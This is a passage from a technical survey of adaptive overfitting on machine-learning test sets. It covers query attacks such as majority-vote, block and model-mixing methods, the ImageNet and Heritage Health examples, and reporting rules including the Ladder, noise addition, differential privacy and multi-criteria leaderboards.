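This left a gap between the attack and the upper bound. If the number of classes rises tenfold, the upper bound implies that keeping the same gain takes at least ten times as many queries, while the theorem about the attack suggests it takes a hundred times as many. Feldman and colleagues conjectured that their analysis of the vote was tight. They also ran the attack on 100,000 random labels. On a log-log plot, the number of queries needed to reach a fixed gain rose with the number of classes at a slope of 1.2 to 1.3, so ten times as many classes took 16 to 20 times as many queries. The increase was probably smaller than the theorem suggests because a fixed gain becomes large relative to 1/m as the number of classes grows, and the attack's accuracy then rises faster than the small-gain formula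 predicts.

In *Open Problem*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) asked other researchers how many accuracy measurements it takes to overfit a multiclass test set by a given amount.

### Acharya and Suresh's block method

Acharya and Suresh answered the question within the year, up to logarithmic factors, with an attack that reaches order sqrt(k/(mn)). They showed that the upper bound has the right dependence on m and that the older attack was inefficient because it guessed at random.

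Their method uses only two of the classes, say 1 and 2. As in the binary case, the analyst divides the test examples into k − 1 blocks of about equal size.

1. Submit a list that guesses 2 everywhere.
2. Change the first block to 1 and submit again, then the second block as well, and so on until the whole list is 1s.
3. For each block, check whether the score went up or down when its guesses changed from 2 to 1. If it went up or stayed the same, predict 1 for the whole block, and otherwise predict 2.

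Suppose the hidden labels of five examples are 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. An analyst who guesses 2 for all five gets one right. Switching every guess to 1 raises the number of right answers by two, to three, so the analyst predicts 1 for all five. Random guessing among three classes would get 1.67 right on average.

The gain is easy to calculate. In a block of s examples, each of the two classes appears s/m times on average. The difference between the two counts has a variance of about 2s/m, because each example adds 1 to it with probability 1/m and subtracts 1 with the same probability. The larger count exceeds the average by half the absolute difference, which comes to sqrt(s/(πm)) in expectation. Adding this up over k − 1 blocks of n/(k − 1) examples and dividing by n gives

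gain ≈ sqrt((k − 1)/(πmn)) ≈ 0.56 · sqrt(k/(mn)).

Acharya and Suresh prove the result with a constant of 1/8 in place of 0.56, for k up to 1 + n/(2m).

With ten classes, 10,000 examples and 101 queries, the block method uses 100 blocks of 100 examples. Each class appears about ten times in a block, and the more common of the two chosen classes appears 11.8 times on average. The final accuracy is therefore 11.8% instead of 10%, a gain of 1.8 points. By the normal approximation, the weighted vote gains 1.6 points from about the same number of queries, so the choice of attack makes little difference for ten classes. For 100 classes, the block method's formula gives more than twice the weighted vote's gain.

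On a multiple-choice exam with four options, the gain is 0.28 · sqrt(k/n), compared with 0.40 · sqrt(k/n) for two classes, so reaching a given gain takes twice as many queries.

The analyst doesn't need to see the test inputs and can instead assign every possible input to a random block. The blocks then differ somewhat in size, but the gain keeps the same order. This version of the method is a point-wise attack. The rate found by Feldman and colleagues can therefore be the limit only for point-wise attacks with uniformly random queries, not for all point-wise attacks, as they had suggested it might be.

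For a single query, Acharya and Suresh also removed the logarithm from the upper bound. The best method is to guess 1 everywhere and then submit all 1s again if the score was at least 1/m, or all 2s if it was lower. No method can gain more than

1/(2 · sqrt(n(m − 1)))

on average, which is 0.17 points for ten classes and 10,000 examples. The method itself gains about 0.13 points. They left open whether the logarithm can go for other small values of k.

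### Many queries and many classes

When k is well above n/m, the upper bound grows in proportion to k rather than √k. An attack can match this bound up to logarithmic factors by working out some labels almost completely and ignoring the rest. Recovering a hidden sequence with m possible values from the number of matches is the board game Mastermind with only the black pegs. Since there are m^n possible labellings, exact recovery takes at least n · ln(m)/ln(n + 1) accuracy queries. For 10,000 examples, this minimum is about 2,500 queries with ten classes and 753 with two.

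Feldman and colleagues' attack for this range recovers a subset of t labels by searching for a labelling that fits all the scores, which takes impossibly long when t is large. Acharya and Suresh found a fast alternative that predicts each label separately. The analyst fixes the guesses on all but t examples. On each of the other t, every class appears in exactly k/m of the k queries, in random order. To predict an example's label, the analyst averages the scores of the queries that assign it each class and picks the class with the highest average.

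The true class adds one right answer to each of its k/m queries, for a total of k/m. Guesses at the other t − 1 examples add noise of about sqrt(kt)/m to that total. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore sqrt(k/t), and the analyst can raise it by working on fewer examples. Acharya and Suresh choose t = 1 + k/(9 ln m), which makes the ratio about 3 · sqrt(ln m). This is enough to give the true class the highest total of all m classes at least three quarters of the time.

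Their proof establishes the rate of growth, but its constants are too conservative for practical use. With ten classes and 1,000 queries, t is 49, which guarantees a gain of only about 0.3 points on 10,000 examples. The block method gains about four points from half as many queries. With 1,000 classes, the proof requires more than 62,000 queries, which exceeds the number of images in ImageNet's test set.

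### Mixing two good models

An attack that lifts random guesses from 50% to 57% accuracy doesn't help a contestant whose model is already right 80% of the time. But the same attack can also improve good models if the contestant has two of them.

Suppose two binary classifiers, A and B, disagree on d of the n test examples. On each of those d examples, exactly one of them is right. The analyst submits random mixtures of the two, tossing a coin at each disagreement to choose A's label or B's. All the mixtures have the same label where the models agree, so only the d disagreements can change the score. Each coin toss is a guess at which model is right, and the average of the two models' scores replaces 50% as the baseline. The analyst keeps the mixtures that score above this average, swaps A and B in those that score below it, and takes a majority vote at each disagreement.

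This is the majority-vote attack on a test set of d examples. The vote picks the right model with probability 1/2 + 0.318 · sqrt(k/d), if k is small compared with d. Only a fraction d/n of the test set benefits, so over the average accuracy of A and B

gain ≈ 0.318 · sqrt(k/d) · d/n = 0.318 · sqrt(kd)/n.

For n = 10,000, k = 100 and d = 1,000, the gain is 1.0 point, compared with 3.2 points if every example were open (d = n). Cutting the number of open examples to a tenth leaves almost a third of the gain, because each mixture's score is also less noisy when fewer guesses contribute to it.

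The vote starts from the average accuracy of the two models, which matters if one is better. Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 78% in this example, with A right on 600 of the 1,000 disagreements and B on 400. The average is 79%, and 100 queries only bring the vote back to A's original 80%.

An analyst can do better by weighting the votes and starting each disagreement at odds of 600 to 400 in favour of A, so that only strong evidence switches the answer to B. By the normal approximation, this raises the test score to about 80.5%. If the test accuracies of A and B equal their population accuracies, the resulting model's population accuracy is about 79.5%, half a point below A's. On fresh data the votes contain no information about which model is right, so each switch from A to B is more likely to lose a correct answer than to gain one.

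With more than two classes, A and B can disagree and both be wrong. The attack can't gain accuracy on those examples, so d should count only the ones where exactly one model is right. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracy implies, so d also tends to be smaller than the models' error rates suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes a recent version of the attack that mixes two language models by choosing between them at random for each prompt.

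### The Heritage Health Prize simulation

Hardt tried this kind of mixing on a model of the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest to predict from medical records how many days each patient would spend in hospital. The organiser, Heritage Provider Network (2013), described it as a two-year, $3 million competition with more than 39,000 entries.

The predictions were numbers instead of classes, and the score was an error, so lower was better. It was the square root of the average squared difference, across patients, between the logarithms of (1 + predicted days) and (1 + actual days). The attack still works if the analyst starts with two lists of predictions and submits combinations that take each patient's prediction from one list or the other at random. The analyst keeps the combinations that beat the two lists' average score and then, for each patient, uses the prediction from the list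 that most of the kept combinations used. The binary attack is the special case in which one list is all 0s and the other all 1s.

The formula also applies to any score that averages a loss over the examples, with d replaced by the sum of the squared differences between the two lists' losses on each example. Patients for whom the two predictions have similar losses contribute almost nothing, and a few for whom the losses differ greatly can account for most of the gain.

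In Hardt's simulation, the error fell from 0.462311 to 0.451868 within about 700 submissions. That drop would have moved an entry from 146th place to sixth on the contest's actual public leaderboard. Seven hundred submissions is a lot, but one real team made 671. Reaching first place took many more because the leader was well ahead of the rest.

Hardt invented the labels in this simulation. According to his notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*, he didn't have the contest's data. He knew there were 70,943 test cases, and took 30% of them for the public leaderboard. He also knew that predicting zero days for everyone scored 0.522, and that the best constant prediction, about 0.2 days, scored 0.486. He generated hospital stays from a simple distribution meant to fit those scores, with no stay for most patients and a random length for the others.

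Hardt's code makes a mistake in the fit by treating 0.522 as the average squared error, when the contest's score was the square root of that average. As a result, the simulated hospital stays were too long and only about 9% of simulated patients had one, whereas the two published scores imply about 18% under the same kind of distribution. Hardt warned readers not to take the numbers as definitive, and the exact ranks deserve little weight. The simulation is still a fair illustration of how a small drop in error can move a team past more than a hundred others when the leaderboard is crowded.

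### The 2019 attack on ImageNet

Feldman and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2019, with real labels and a real model. They attacked the 50,000 test images of ImageNet's 2012 contest, starting from a ResNet-50, an image classifier that was then close to the state of the art. It labelled 75.1% of the test images correctly. The only information the attack took from the model was its probability for each of the 1,000 classes on each image.

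They tried three versions of the weighted vote, each with 5,200 queries, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| What the attack may change | Images open | Classes per image | Gain over 75.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.42 points |
| Labels of the least confident images | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.44 points |
| The same images, top two classes only | 10,000 | 2 | 3.0 points |

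The first version starts with the model's probabilities as the odds for each image and updates them using the scores of lists of random guesses among all 1,000 classes. Each list gets about 50 of the 50,000 images right, give or take seven, so its score gives very little information about any one image. The combined scores of 5,200 lists can change the model's answer only where two classes were nearly tied. The gain of 0.42 percentage points amounts to 210 images.

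For the second version, Feldman and colleagues kept the model's answers on the 40,000 images where it was most confident and attacked only the other 10,000. This attack can't correct any mistakes among the 40,000, but random guesses on those images no longer add noise to the scores.

This is consistent with the formula for mixing two models, in which the gain increases with the number of open examples, because that formula assumes every open example is a 50/50 guess. If the model is 99% sure of an image and usually right, weak evidence will almost never justify changing its prediction, so leaving the image open adds noise and hardly any chance of a gain.

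The third version also restricts each guess to the model's two most probable classes. This raises the chance that a guess is right from one in 1,000 to a reasonable level and makes the problem close to the binary case. It also limits accuracy to 85.3%, the share of test images whose true class is among the model's top two, even if the attack can change its prediction on all 50,000 images. Allowing the top four classes would raise the limit to 91.0%, and the top ten to 95.3%, but the same number of queries gains less when there are more classes to choose from. After 5,200 queries, the attack was still far from the limit. It had gained a net 1,500 correct predictions, while the most it could gain was about 5,100, the number of images for which the model's second choice is correct.

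Feldman and colleagues suggest applying the multiclass bounds to any real benchmark by taking n as the number of examples that are still hard for the best available model and m as the number of labels that remain about equally plausible for each of those examples. Once the analyst has a good model, a 1,000-class benchmark can behave like a much smaller problem with two to ten classes.

Even so, three points is much less than the 12.6 points the weighted vote would gain from 5,200 queries on 50,000 coin-toss labels. Feldman and colleagues also think that a well-meaning developer is less likely to accidentally carry out an attack that requires this much preparation.

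An analyst could have gained more than three points from the same number of queries. The weighted vote is a point-wise attack, and 5,200 queries on 10,000 open images is well into the range where exact reconstruction does better. With exact scores, a coin-weighing scheme can determine in 1,880 queries which of the 10,000 first choices are right, if the analyst fills the remaining places with labels that are certain to be wrong. Another 1,880 queries do the same for the second choices. After about 3,760 queries, the analyst could correct every image among the 10,000 whose true class was the second choice.

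## Reporting rules that withhold or blur scores

The attacks described so far rely on an organiser who answers every query with the exact test accuracy. An organiser can instead withhold most scores or add random noise to each one. Both approaches make overfitting grow more slowly with the number of queries, but honest developers also learn less about their models.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder displays a new score only if it beats the last displayed score by more than a margin η. Blum and Hardt state this rule in terms of loss. To state it in terms of accuracy, let a_t be the test accuracy of the t-th submission and R_t the score displayed after it.

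1. Start with R_0 below any possible score.
2. If a_t is greater than R_{t−1} + η, set R_t to a_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise leave the display unchanged, so that R_t = R_{t−1}.

With a margin of one point, a contestant whose submissions score 80.2%, 80.9%, 81.4%, 80.7% and 83.1% sees 80, 80, 81, 81 and 83. The contestant can't tell whether the fourth submission was slightly worse than the third or much worse.

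This removes most of the information that the majority-vote attack needs. On 4,000 examples, when the display shows 50%, about one random submission in ten scores above 51% and changes the display. When it shows 51%, only one in 175 scores high enough to change it, and at 52%, fewer than one in 10,000 does. The display changes only a few times in 400 submissions, whereas plain scores would show whether each of the 400 was above or below 50%.

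Blum and Hardt judge the rule by its leaderboard error. If p_i is the population accuracy of the i-th submission, then

leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of | R_t − max(p_1, ..., p_t) |.

Leaderboard error is small when the displayed score is always close to the true accuracy of the best model so far. The organiser can achieve this without giving an accurate score, or any score, for the other submissions.

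### Few releases mean few transcripts

The display can rise at most about 1/η times, because each rise is at least η and no score exceeds 1. To write down a whole transcript, it is enough to record when each rise happened and what the new score was. There are k possible times and about 1/η possible scores, so the number of transcripts is roughly

(k/η)^(1/η).

Its logarithm is (1/η) · ln(k/η), compared with k ln(n + 1) for exact scores. By the same union bound and Hoeffding's inequality as before, the test accuracy of every submission is within about

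sqrt(ln(k/η) / (2ηn))

of its population accuracy. The display can differ from the best test accuracy by up to η, so the leaderboard error is at most about

η + sqrt(ln(k/η) / (2ηn)).

A larger margin makes the display coarser, but a smaller one allows more releases. The two terms are equal when η³ = ln(k/η)/(2n). With a margin of that size, the leaderboard error is of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions now appears in the error bound only inside a logarithm. With Blum and Hardt's exact count of transcripts and the best margin for 10,000 examples, the error is at most 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million, each with 95% confidence. These guarantees are weak, but the same method gives no useful limit for 1,000 exact scores.

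Blum and Hardt also prove that no reporting rule can guarantee a leaderboard error below order sqrt(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. Suppose that k − 1 models have a population accuracy of 50% and one has 50% + ε. A rule with a leaderboard error below ε/3 would have to raise the displayed score when the better model arrives and not before, which would identify that model. But the highest test score among the other models is about sqrt(log k / n) above 50% by chance, so no rule can reliably identify the better model from n examples unless ε is at least of that order.

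For n = 10,000 examples, ignoring logarithms and constants, the upper bound is n^(−1/3), or 4.6 points, and the lower bound is n^(−1/2), or one point.

### A version that sets its own margin

A margin is hard to choose before a contest opens, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without parameters. The organiser compares each submission with the current best, example by example, and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. The organiser then publishes a new score only if it beats the old one by more than s/sqrt(n). This is roughly a paired t-test at the 15% significance level.

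The margin is smaller for similar models, whose scores share most of their noise. On a test set of 10,000 examples, it is about 0.32 points if one model is right and the other wrong on 1,000 of them. For two random submissions, which differ on about half the examples, it is 0.71 points. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because the submissions depend on earlier answers and the organiser doesn't correct for repeated testing.

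They tried this version in their simulated contest with 4,000 public labels. Most submissions now get no score of their own, so the original majority-vote attack would have been a poor test. Instead, they had the analyst take the majority vote of only the random submissions that raised the displayed score. Without a margin, about ln k of k random submissions would set a new record, or six to seven out of 400, and the margin reduces this further. The displayed score overstated the final vote's accuracy by no more than the expected gain from the best of k random guesses, which is a little over two points for 400 guesses. The ordinary attack gains seven points when plain scores are reported.

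Blum and Hardt also replayed the photo-quality contest, using the 1,785 of 1,830 submissions that they could process. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, which was well within the noise. When they compared the public leader with each of the next nine submissions on the private data, only two differed significantly from it after correction for multiple tests.

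This shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to the rankings in an ordinary contest. The top submissions did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, so there was hardly any overfitting, and the contest can't show whether the Ladder would have prevented it.

### How analysts can still climb

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) presents a simple attack on the parameter-free version. The analyst submits a list of half 1s and half 0s, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission. If both changed labels become right, the score rises by 2/n. The two submissions differ only in those labels, so the margin is only about 1.4/n and the leaderboard shows the new score. Correcting a single label wouldn't be enough, because it would raise the score by 1/n, which is exactly the margin for a one-label change. With random labels, a quarter of swaps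 succeed, so an analyst who tries 500 separate pairs on 1,000 examples can expect to reach 75% accuracy.

The fixed-margin Ladder blocks this attack because a gain of two labels is far below the margin. Zheng's simpler version of the rule drops the separate comparison with η and displays the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η. Its bound is nearly the same, with log k in place of log(kn).

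An analyst with several accounts weakens the guarantee, since each account has its own displayed score. For M accounts, Zheng's bound is of order (M log k / n)^(1/3). If the analyst opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no protection beyond rounding. Blum and Hardt had suggested avoiding this by running one copy of the Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

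Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't protect the test labels either. In another attack by Zheng, the analyst submits a random list of labels from one account, then changes one label and submits the result from a second account. Whichever account ranks higher has the better label. Repeating this for the other labels recovers them all.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, tested the Ladder on small data sets of the kind common in medicine. One simulation had 120 examples, of which about 40 were used for leaderboard scores, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. In the first attack, modelled on Freedman's paradox, the analyst submits a model for each feature, then fits one equation to the features with the best scores. The Ladder largely stopped this, because the displayed score didn't change after the 249th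 feature and the analyst couldn't rank the others.

But the last rise in the display identifies one good feature. In a second attack, the analyst keeps that feature and submits every two-feature model that includes it. The analyst then keeps the added feature that produced the last rise in that round, and adds one more feature in the same way in each later round. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the mean squared error was about 0.4 on the leaderboard, although its expected value on new data was close to 1.

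This doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem. With 40 examples and 10,000 submissions, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) is about 0.7, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. It also assumes a score between 0 and 1, but squared error has no upper limit.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed blurring the displayed score. The organiser draws new samples from the test examples with replacement, scores the submission on each, and displays the average. With ten samples, the noise hid which feature had caused the last rise in score, but with 100 or 1,000 it didn't. This method overfitted less than the Ladder in every setting they tried. An analyst could still average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so they advise organisers to reject repeated or nearly identical submissions.

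Large test sets don't solve the problem entirely. Hardt's "shifted majority attack" modifies the majority-vote attack so that the displayed score keeps changing. An analyst who already knows some of the labels for certain can raise or lower a submission's score by a known amount by deliberately getting more or fewer of them right. To measure a set of guesses on the other examples, the analyst submits it repeatedly, getting more of the known labels right each time, until the displayed score changes. Subtracting the known labels' contribution from the new score gives the accuracy of the guesses.

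Each measurement narrows the gap between the current displayed score and a perfect score. Hardt shows that a rule with a leaderboard error of α/2 allows about 1/(3α) measurements, each accurate to within α. If the displayed scores are close to the true test accuracies, the analyst can use these measurements for a majority vote, which has a bias of order sqrt(1/(αn)). The rule can have the assumed error only if this bias isn't much larger than α. So α³ must be at least of order 1/n, which means α is at least of order n^(−1/3).

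Both versions of the Ladder display scores close to the test accuracy, so neither can beat n^(−1/3).

### Adding noise to every score

An organiser can also answer every query but add a normally distributed random error, with standard deviation τ, to each answer. An analyst running the majority-vote attack still reverses the lists that score low, but sometimes mistakes a bad list for a good one because of the error.

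A random submission's score has standard deviation σ = 1/(2 sqrt(n)). The noise multiplies the attack's gain by σ/sqrt(σ² + τ²), which is close to σ/τ when τ is much larger than σ. The gain of 0.318 · sqrt(k/n) then becomes about

0.16 · sqrt(k) / (τn).

Doubling the noise halves what the attack gains but doubles the error that the organiser adds. The two errors are of the same order when τ² is about sqrt(k)/n, which gives

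τ ≈ k^(1/4) / sqrt(n).

Smith describes a simple rule that adds noise of this size. Its expected error is also of order k^(1/4)/sqrt(n), no matter how the analyst chooses the queries.

For 1,000 queries on 10,000 examples, τ is 5.6 points, and the attack's gain falls from ten points to about 0.9. But with this much noise, a developer would have little chance of detecting a real improvement of two points. With a million examples, τ is 0.56 points and the same improvement would be clear.

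Submitting the same model many times doesn't defeat this rule, because every repetition counts towards k and the organiser sets the noise level based on all k queries.

### Why noise works against every analyst

The calculation above covers only one attack. The general proof uses differential privacy. A randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing any one example in its data set barely changes the probability of any outcome. In symbols, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one example, and any set S of outcomes,

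P(outcome in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in S, given x′) + δ,

where ε and δ are small.

Take one test example and replace it with a fresh one from the same source. If the reporting rule is private, the analyst is almost as likely to end up with any particular final model as before. The original example is now a fresh example for that model, because the analyst's answers no longer depend on it. So the model's chance of being right on an example in the test set is at most slightly higher than its chance on a fresh one. Averaging over all n examples gives

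expected test accuracy ≤ e^ε · expected population accuracy + δ.

For ε = 0.05 and a negligible δ, the average bias is at most 5.1 points. This bound holds however the analyst uses the answers, because further computation on private answers can't make them less private.

Changing one test example changes an accuracy score by at most 1/n, so adding noise much larger than 1/n keeps each example private by making the scores before and after the change hard to tell apart. Ignoring logarithms, one answer with noise of scale τ has a privacy loss ε of about 1/(τn). Over k adaptive answers, ε grows in proportion to sqrt(k) rather than k, so the total is about sqrt(k)/(τn).

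The transfer theorem turns this into a guarantee for all the answers at once. If a rule is private with parameter ε, and its answers are within ε of the test accuracies, then with high probability they are also within a constant times ε of the population accuracies. The total error is therefore of order

τ + sqrt(k)/(τn).

These are the same two terms as for the majority-vote attack, and they balance at the same noise level, k^(1/4)/sqrt(n).

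Dwork and colleagues first proved the theorem with an error of order k^(1/5)/n^(2/5), ignoring logarithms. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved this to k^(1/4)/sqrt(n). To keep the error within α, an organiser who adds noise to the scores needs on the order of sqrt(k)/α² test examples, compared with k/α² without noise. For 1,000 queries and an error of five percentage points, that is about 12,600 examples with noise and 400,000 without, omitting constants and logarithms.

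Adding noise to scores can be worse than splitting the test set when n is small, so the constants in the bounds matter in practice. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) gives a simpler proof of the transfer theorem with much better constants. It shows that noise beats splitting at far smaller sample sizes than earlier proofs could.

Normally distributed noise is occasionally very large, so with many queries some answer will probably be far off. *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) instead uses noise that can't exceed a fixed limit. This requires on the order of sqrt(k log(1/(αβ)))/α² examples, where β is the permitted chance of failure.

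Feldman and Steinke scale the noise to the standard deviation of each query. If a model is right 99% of the time, its correctness on one example has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a random guess, so it needs much less noise. Up to logarithms and a smaller extra term, each answer is about as accurate as if the organiser had computed it on n/sqrt(k) fresh examples. For 1,000 queries on 10,000 examples, that is 316 examples per query, compared with ten if the organiser split the test set evenly among the queries.

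### The Shaky Ladder

Hardt combined the two approaches in 2017. His Shaky Ladder adds noise when it compares a submission with the current best, and adds fresh noise to any score it displays.

This needs less noise than blurring every answer. A known technique in differential privacy, the sparse vector technique, makes it possible to run many noisy comparisons while paying almost nothing for those that end in "no improvement". Only the releases add up. If the rule has a leaderboard error of α, there are about 1/α releases. With privacy parameter ε per release, leaving out logarithms and constants,

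total privacy parameter = ε · sqrt(1/α) and noise = 1/(εn).

Both contribute to the error, so set both equal to α. The first equation gives ε = α^(3/2). Substituting this into the second gives α^(5/2) = 1/n, and therefore

α = n^(−0.4).

The full bound is of order (log k)^(2/5) · (log(kn))^(1/5) / n^(2/5). For large test sets this is smaller than the Ladder's n^(−1/3). The limit on rules that display something close to the test accuracy doesn't apply here, because the noise is too large for the displayed score to be that close.

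A leaderboard rule whose error shrinks faster than n^(−0.4) would also beat the best known method for answering adaptive queries in general, which is a harder problem. By Hardt's earlier argument, an analyst can turn a good leaderboard rule into a method for answering about 1/(3α) arbitrary queries with error α. When α is n^(−0.4), this gives about n^0.4 queries, and the noise rule's error for that many queries, k^(1/4)/sqrt(n), is also n^(−0.4).

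Hardt nevertheless conjectured that n^(−1/2) is achievable, because the attack is so sensitive to noise. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/sqrt(n), less than the theorem requires, removed most of the bias. The formula for the noisy majority vote gives a similar result, with noise of that size cutting the gain to about a sixth.

### The limit near n² queries

The noise rule's error of k^(1/4)/sqrt(n) reaches 1 when k is about n², so the guarantee is useless beyond that point. For 10,000 examples, the limit is about 100 million queries. Better noise can't raise it much if the organiser must answer every query accurately in a reasonable amount of computing time.

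Hardt and Ullman proved the first result of this kind in 2014, for slightly more than n³ queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowered the number to order n², which matches the number that adding noise can handle, up to logarithmic factors. Both results assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are called one-way functions.

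In both proofs, the analyst works out which examples the organiser holds. The method comes from fingerprinting codes, which were invented to trace pirated copies of films or software to the customers who leaked them. Each customer gets a copy with a different pattern of marks, and the marks that survive in a pirated copy identify at least one of the customers who leaked it. In the proofs, the examples correspond to the customers and the organiser's answers correspond to the pirated copy. Encryption keeps the organiser from learning how a query treats examples outside the data set, since that information could help the organiser give a safe answer.

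Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers about one example for every n² queries, so recovering all n takes about n³. With Steinke and Ullman's codes, which adapt from query to query, the analyst recovers nearly all the examples within order n² queries. The analyst can then ask a question whose answer on the data set is completely different from its answer on the population.

This works only if each example has enough features. If each example consists of d yes-or-no features and n is much larger than 2^d, the data set contains nearly every possible example in about the right proportion, and overfitting is impossible. If d is on the order of n², the limit applies even to an organiser with unlimited computing power.

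The Ladder can handle far more than n² submissions without contradicting these results, because a small leaderboard error doesn't require an accurate answer to every query. Blum and Hardt introduced leaderboard error partly for this reason.

### How the errors grow

The table shows how the bounds grow with k for n = 10,000, using natural logarithms. It omits all constants, so readers can compare growth down each column but can't tell which rule is best at a given k.

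| Queries k | Models fixed in advance, plain scores | Adaptive, plain scores | Adaptive, noisy scores | Ladder | Shaky Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 10 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 32 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 10 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | over 100 | 32 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 4.3 | over 100 | 100 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

As the number of queries rises from 100 to a million, the bound grows by a factor of 100 for plain scores, by a factor of ten for noisy scores, and by less than 20% for the Ladder. However, the bound for noisy scores applies to every answer, while the two Ladder columns cover only the best score so far.

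At a million queries and this test set size, the extra logarithms in the Shaky Ladder's bound cancel the gain from its better exponent in n.

### Developers who respond only to clear improvements

Few benchmarks use any of these rules, but Blum and Hardt suggest that careful researchers may get much the same protection without them. If analysts use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves. They can see the scores of the other models, but those scores don't affect what they do next.

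Few transcripts are then possible, as in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no answers. Even if a developer makes 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples and acts on the exact scores of up to ten clear improvements, the bias is at most 8.6 points with 95% confidence.

How well this describes real developers depends on what they count as an improvement. The Ladder's guarantee for 10,000 examples requires a margin of several points, but many developers would keep a change that adds a few tenths of a point. They may also learn from failures, for example by abandoning an approach after a low score that the Ladder would have hidden. Allouah and Duchi call Blum and Hardt's suggestion a prominent explanation for why benchmarks have stayed reliable, but they show that it can fail when a benchmark has several criteria and therefore several ways to be the best.

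## Benchmarks that report several scores at once

The Ladder announces only new best scores, which limits overfitting because there are few of them when each model gets a single score. Many current benchmarks score models on several criteria, and users who weigh the criteria differently can disagree about which model is best. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi asked whether announcing only new bests still protects a benchmark with d criteria.

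Rankings can depend heavily on how the scores are weighted. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed votes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Among 53 models, minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Jung and colleagues built an interface where users set their own weights and see the resulting ranking. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, replace the single ranking with a Pareto frontier, which leaves out a model only if another model beats it on every criterion. They found three Arena models on the frontier when the criteria were coding, mathematics and instruction-following.

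### How many models can each be the best

Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, and six models each score 70% on a different pair of tasks and 50% on the other two. All six average 60%, so on a Ladder that ranks by the average, the first submission sets the displayed score and the other five leave it unchanged.

Suppose that as each model arrives, a user asks for a ranking that counts only that model's two good tasks, weighted equally. The new model scores 70%, while every other model scores at most 60% because it is good at no more than one of those tasks. Each of the six models therefore leads by at least ten points when it arrives, and the organiser has to announce a new score every time.

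The number of such models grows quickly with the number of tasks. With ten tasks and models that are each good at five, there are 252 models, each the best by four points under its own weighting. With 20 tasks and models that are each good at ten, there are 184,756, but the margin falls to two points because some models share nine of their ten good tasks. Leaving out models that overlap too much keeps the margin from shrinking further, and the number of remaining models still grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Allouah and Duchi prove this with a different construction, in which every model leads by at least 1/48, or about two points.

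An analyst can use these announcements to answer arbitrary queries about the test set, even though the organiser meant only to track the best model. The analyst designed the models and so knows the 70% in advance. The analyst can also make a model's accuracy on every task rise or fall slightly with some other quantity, such as the test accuracy of a random labelling. If the changes are small compared with the ten-point margin, the new model is still the best and the organiser announces its score. Subtracting the known 70% from that score gives this quantity.

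### How large the test set must be

In each round of Allouah and Duchi's setting, a developer submits a model and a user chooses d nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The organiser reports an estimate of the highest population score under those weights among all submissions so far. Both the models and the weights may depend on earlier reports.

Fix a small permitted error and a small probability of failure. Let n* be the smallest test set for which, on any benchmark with d criteria, some reporting rule keeps all k reports accurate. Allouah and Duchi prove that n* grows

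- in proportion to log k, for any fixed d
- in proportion to sqrt(k), once d is at least a constant times log k.

The sqrt(k) here describes how many test examples are needed with the best possible reporting rule, while sqrt(k/n) is the bias from plain scores. With plain scores, n has to grow in proportion to k, as Feldman and Steinke note, but with noisy scores it has to grow only roughly like sqrt(k). When k rises from 100 to a million, log k triples, sqrt(k) grows by a factor of 100, and k grows by a factor of 10,000.

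With many criteria, an organiser who announces only new bests therefore needs a test set of the same order as an organiser who answers every query accurately. The lower bound follows from the construction above. If there are k models that can each be the best in turn, the organiser answers k adaptive queries through the announcements, and by Steinke and Ullman's result, any rule that does this accurately needs at least order sqrt(k) examples. Allouah and Duchi's bound holds even if users choose all the weightings before the contest opens.

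Allouah and Duchi define "frontier capacity" as the number of models that can successively become the best by a given margin. For a fixed margin, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria d, so it reaches k when d is of order log k. Below that point, the penalty for adaptivity is roughly the square root of the capacity. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't show whether five or ten criteria is already a large number.

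The problem remains even if the organiser names only the best model and never gives a score. The analyst can submit two models with the same profile of strengths, one encoding the unknown quantity and the other a known threshold. The winner shows whether the quantity is above or below the threshold, up to a small error. Each repetition with a new threshold roughly halves the range of possible values, and the required test set size is still of order sqrt(k).

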